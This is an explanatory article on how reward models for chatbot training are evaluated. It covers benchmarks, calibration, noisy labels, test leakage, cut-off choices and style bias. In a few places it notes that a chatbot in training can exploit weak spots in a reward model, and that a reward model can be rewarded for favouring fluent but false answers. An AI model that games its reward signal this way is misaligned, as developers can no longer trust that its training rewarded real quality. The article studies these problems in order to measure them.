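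Adding any constant to both tax scores would leave pairwise accuracy at 100%. This is harmless when a system picks the best answer to one question, but it matters when a developer filters training data from many questions. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) trained small reward models on HelpSteer's helpfulness grades, with or without each prompt's average grade as a target, and had each model keep its highest-scoring 30% of responses to 1,123 new prompts. At the larger of two sizes, the models trained without the averages ordered responses to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs against 75.3%). But the responses they kept had an average grade 0.118 points lower on the scale from 0 to 4, so a developer choosing by pairwise accuracy would have picked the worse model for filtering.

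A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions of similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 90% confident about 100 pairs and gets 75 right, and 60% confident about another 100 and gets 60 right, the gaps are 15 points and 0, and the error is 7.5 points. *WildReward* used half of its test pairs to fit a formula that converts score differences into probabilities, then measured the error on the other half. Its result therefore describes the adjusted scores, which may be much better calibrated than the raw ones. If 80% of thumbs are up, a model that predicts 80% for every response has no calibration error, but it is useless for ranking responses. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that the best-calibrated reward models also tended to be accurate, but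 the link was imperfect.

A fourth measure is the quality of the response that a reward model picks from several. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) increased the number of candidates from 1 to 32 and tracked how often the pick was correct. On one set of programming problems, many reward models' picks got worse as the number rose, because a larger group is more likely to contain a bad response that the model wrongly scores highly. Pairwise accuracy on typical responses can fail to reveal these errors. Measuring the quality of the pick doesn't show whether a reward model gives every response a low score when all of them are bad.

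### The public tests

The first widely used benchmark was *RewardBench* (2024), which pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. A reward model can do well on many pairs by picking the response that a stronger language model wrote, so Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* as a harder test. They had GPT-4o write both responses in most pairs and put a subtle error in one.

Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The other has 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and a program has marked every response right or wrong.

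*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from unreleased conversations with real users. In five of its six parts, the reward model has to pick one good response out of four.

| Test | Who or what decided the labels | Score from guessing | A strong published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Mostly earlier tests, with checks by hand | 50% | 94.3% |
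| RM-Bench | Programs for mathematics and code, people for the rest | 50% | 82.6% |
| PPE, votes | Users of Chatbot Arena | 50% | 68.6% |
| PPE, correctness | Programs | 50% | 69% |
| RewardBench 2 | Programs, language models and people | 25% | 84.1% |

All of these scores come from models released in 2024 or 2025, and scores in different rows aren't comparable. If a reward model wins 90% of its comparisons and the results are independent, it picks the right response out of four only 73% of the time (0.9³). So part of the 20-point drop that Malik and colleagues report between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 comes from choosing among four responses instead of two. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each group of four into three separate comparisons, which makes its RewardBench 2 scores look higher than the official ones.

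Researchers still use these tests. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses RewardBench 2, PPE, RM-Bench and two others. Newer benchmarks often focus on one field. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), for example, focuses on law, and its main measure is still pairwise accuracy.

### Tests of absolute judgement

Several responses to one prompt can all deserve a thumbs-up, and the Ties subset of RewardBench 2 comes closest to testing how reward models score such responses. One of its 102 prompts asks for a colour of the rainbow, which has seven right answers. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones. Scores of 3.0 for red, 2.6 for green and 1.0 for brown meet both conditions. If green scored 1.2, the order would still be correct, but the gap between red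 and green (1.8) would be larger than the gap between green and brown (0.2).

The best model overall in the published results scored 81.2 on Ties, while another with a lower overall score reached 90.6, so Ties seems to measure a separate skill. But researchers often leave it out. Both *Calibrated Preference Learning* and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) dropped Ties because it didn't fit their format of choosing one winner.

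Even Ties doesn't test whether a score means "good enough", because subtracting 10 from every score for a prompt wouldn't change the result. PPE's right-or-wrong labels have the same form as thumbs, but Frick and colleagues rescale the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1 before calculating the AUROC. They also discard prompts whose responses were all right or all wrong, and most prompts whose responses were nearly all right or nearly all wrong. An absolute judgement would be most useful on those prompts. *Poolwise* compares responses to different prompts, but it uses only their order, so it can't check the zero point either. To find out whether a positive score predicts a thumbs-up, a developer has to test the model on thumbs data.

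### Do good scores lead to good chatbots?

Frick and colleagues have the most direct evidence. They had nine reward models each choose training pairs from the same 128,000 responses, trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on each set with DPO, and put the resulting chatbots on Chatbot Arena. People cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing. Accuracy on PPE's human votes best predicted the chatbots' ranking, and they report an overall correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ranking. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which topped the RewardBench leaderboard that autumn, produced a chatbot that did no better than the Llama model it started from.

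However, the correlation of 0.77 comes from only nine models, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers identified the best measure after trying many. They also found that a reward model's performance in its weakest categories predicted the outcome better than its average performance, which makes sense if a chatbot in training can exploit any weak spot.

Malik and colleagues found that how well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's usefulness depends on how a developer uses the model. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 responses, their RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train a chatbot with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Very poor reward models produced poor chatbots, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well. Some of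 the top scorers did badly because their developers had built them on a different language model from the chatbot. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a leading reward model rather than use the model itself.

Most other estimates rest on too little data to settle anything:

| Test | Correlation with later results | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 0.55, against 0.21 for RewardBench | Four reward models |
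| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 for picking responses, 0.37 after PPO | Apparently six reward models |
| PRMB, on counselling | 0.70, against 0.63 for RewardBench 2 | Apparently nine reward models |
| HelpSteer3, ordinary accuracy | 0.37 | All the models scored between 73% and 76% |

The figures in the middle two rows come from *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) and *PRMB* (2026). The numbers of models are inferred from the correlations, since a rank correlation can take only certain values for a given number of items. The last row comes from *R-Align* (2026), which studied reward models that write out their reasoning. A stricter score that also checked the reasoning had a correlation of 0.95 with results after training, so some correct verdicts were probably based on bad reasoning.

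A reward model's score on a public preference dataset is useful for ruling out weak models or for choosing a model to select among responses. It poorly predicts which of several good reward models will work best in reinforcement learning.

### The ceiling that wrong labels set

If some test labels are wrong, even a perfect reward model can't score 100%. Let a be the model's true accuracy and f the share of labels flipped at random. The model agrees with a label if both are right or both are wrong, so

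observed accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)f = f + a(1 − 2f).

With 20% of the labels flipped, a perfect model scores 80%. Models that are truly 95% and 90% accurate score 77% and 74%, so the gap between them shrinks from 5 points to 3. Suppose the two models disagree on 50 of 1,000 items, and the better model is right on all 50. Clean labels would match the better model on all 50, but the noisy labels would match it on about 40 and the worse model on about 10. With only 100 items, the models would disagree on about five, and the worse model would score higher about 6% of the time.

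The 63% agreement between researchers and annotators on HH-RLHF implies a ceiling of this kind. If both groups make independent mistakes at the same rate f, they agree with probability (1 − f)² + f², which gives an f of about 24.5%. A perfect model would then score about 76% on that dataset. This estimate treats all disagreement as error, although much of it reflects differences in taste.

Low ceilings on scores may explain why good judges often score similarly. On PPE's human votes, the best reward model and the best single language-model judge differ by about one point. In *Poolwise*, a random 30% of HelpSteer responses had an average grade of 2.83, and the highest-graded 30% averaged 3.73. Six reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters picked sets averaging 3.20 to 3.33. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a far more capable model, picked a set averaging 3.23. Only one person graded each HelpSteer response,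 which may have left little room for a better judge to score higher.

A reward model can also score above the ceiling by learning users' mistakes. Suppose 20% of thumbs are wrong because users approve of fluent answers with false claims. A model that rewards those answers would agree with every held-out thumb, while a model that always detects the false claims would agree with 80%. The test would rank the worse model higher, and a larger test with the same errors would make that ranking more statistically certain.

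Testing a reward model on the same kind of label used to train it can miss the model's flaws. Meta's heart classifier predicted later heart reactions well but still rewarded needless goodbyes. Language models that act as judges have a similar problem. *Preference Leakage* (2025) trained chatbots on text written by one language model and then had the same model judge them. In most of the pairings it tested, the judge strongly favoured the chatbot trained on its own text. A test needs at least some labels from another source, such as a program that checks the answer or an expert who looks up the facts.

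### How the cut-off can change the winner

When researchers make a thumbs test from grades, their choice of cut-off can decide which reward model wins. Here two models score five responses:

| Grade | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

If a grade of 3 or more counts as a thumbs-up, X scores every thumbs-up above every thumbs-down, so its AUROC is 1. Y scores the response graded 3 below both bad ones, so it orders four of the six thumbs-up/thumbs-down pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.67. If a thumbs-up requires at least a 4, X's AUROC falls to 0.67, because it scores the response graded 3 above both good ones, and Y's rises to 1.

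X is better at rejecting bad responses and Y is better at recognising good ones, and a developer might want either. Published conversions use both strict and lenient rules, so anyone claiming that one reward model predicts thumbs better than another should report results at more than one cut-off.

### Leaked test questions

A test loses its value if the reward model has already trained on the questions. Lambert describes finding such overlap by searching the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) ran this search after the RewardBench team warned them of a possible leak. In their 80,000 training pairs, they found runs of at least eight words from 673 RewardBench prompts, more than a fifth of the benchmark. Preference 700K, another popular training set, overlapped with 800 of the prompts.

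The leak doesn't seem to have inflated their scores. After they removed about 5,000 pairs and retrained, one reward model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the other's from 93.8 to 94.3. One possible reason is that the leaked prompts came with different responses, and the preferences between those responses may have conflicted with RewardBench's. A leak that included the benchmark's responses and preference labels would be more serious.

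Searching the preference data for test questions isn't enough, because a reward model starts from a language model that may already have been trained on the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models a few examples from each of 20 benchmarks and had them continue the text. Some wrote out other test questions with their options and answers. Word matching also misses paraphrased questions.

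Fresh prompts help for a while, so Malik and colleagues used unreleased ones. New votes from Chatbot Arena can replace PPE's human votes at any time.

### Style and length

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a reward model scored three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one scored 4.48. A copy that said "entanglement" instead of "superposition" scored 4.47, and a longer version of that wrong description scored 4.66.

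*RM-Bench* measures this weakness using three versions of every response: a short one, a detailed one, and a detailed one with headings and other formatting. It compares each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one, giving nine comparisons per prompt. The table shows accuracy by which answer had the more elaborate style. The lower three rows come from *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

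| Reward model | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, training adjusted against style bias | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% |

The 2024 model did worse than guessing when the wrong answer looked better. Its successor is much less affected by appearance, but its accuracy still falls by almost 22 points from the first column to the last. In the Gemma experiment, weakening the style bias raised accuracy by 10.2 points in the hardest column and lowered it by 5.6 in the easiest. A test containing only pairs in which the better answer is also longer would have shown this improvement as a drop in accuracy.

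### Tests from an organisation's own labels

A company that logs thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can build a test from its own users' questions. Splitting the log at random is risky, because one person's labels would appear in both the training and test sets. If one user gives a thumbs-up to everything and always asks about football in Portuguese, the reward model can learn to recognise that user and predict their test labels without judging the answers. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites research that found this kind of shared source to be among the most common ways test data leaks.

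It is safer to keep all of a user's labels in either the training set or the test set. The test labels should also be collected later than the training labels, since a reward model in use has to score responses from newer versions of the chatbot to questions about newer events. Near-copies of a prompt also need to be in the same set.

Developers who repeatedly use the same labels to compare reward models can overestimate the best scorer. Suppose a team tests 20 reward models on 500 labels, and each model's true rate of agreement with thumbs is 75%. If their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 78.6% on average. The team could avoid this by choosing a model on one set of labels and reporting its score on another, used only once.

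Experts can then re-rate a random sample of the test without seeing the original thumbs. If they disagree with 80 of 400 labels, about 20% of the test's labels are doubtful, and the developer can use that figure to estimate the ceiling on measured accuracy. The 400 expert labels can also serve as a smaller, cleaner test. Pan and colleagues similarly chose their settings on noisy labels and kept clean ones for the final test.

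The last check is to compare the reward model's predictions with what happens when people use the chatbot. Meta did this for its heart classifier, but the check is most informative when at least one of the chatbots was trained against the reward model.

The argument for a custom test is that it is more relevant than a public benchmark. *UXBench Pro* (2026) argues that the leading public benchmarks mainly measure correctness or usefulness for training, not whether a reward model captures what different users want. A company's own thumbs data at least comes from the people it serves, and outsiders are less likely to have trained on it. So far, the measured advantage of a specialised test is small. The counselling benchmark's lead over RewardBench 2 is based on nine models and could easily be chance.

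With a private test, outsiders also can't see whether the company chose the dates, cut-off or measure that suited its model, and the company usually can't publish its users' conversations to let them check. By contrast, Skywork's training data was public, so the RewardBench team could warn its developers about the leaked prompts.
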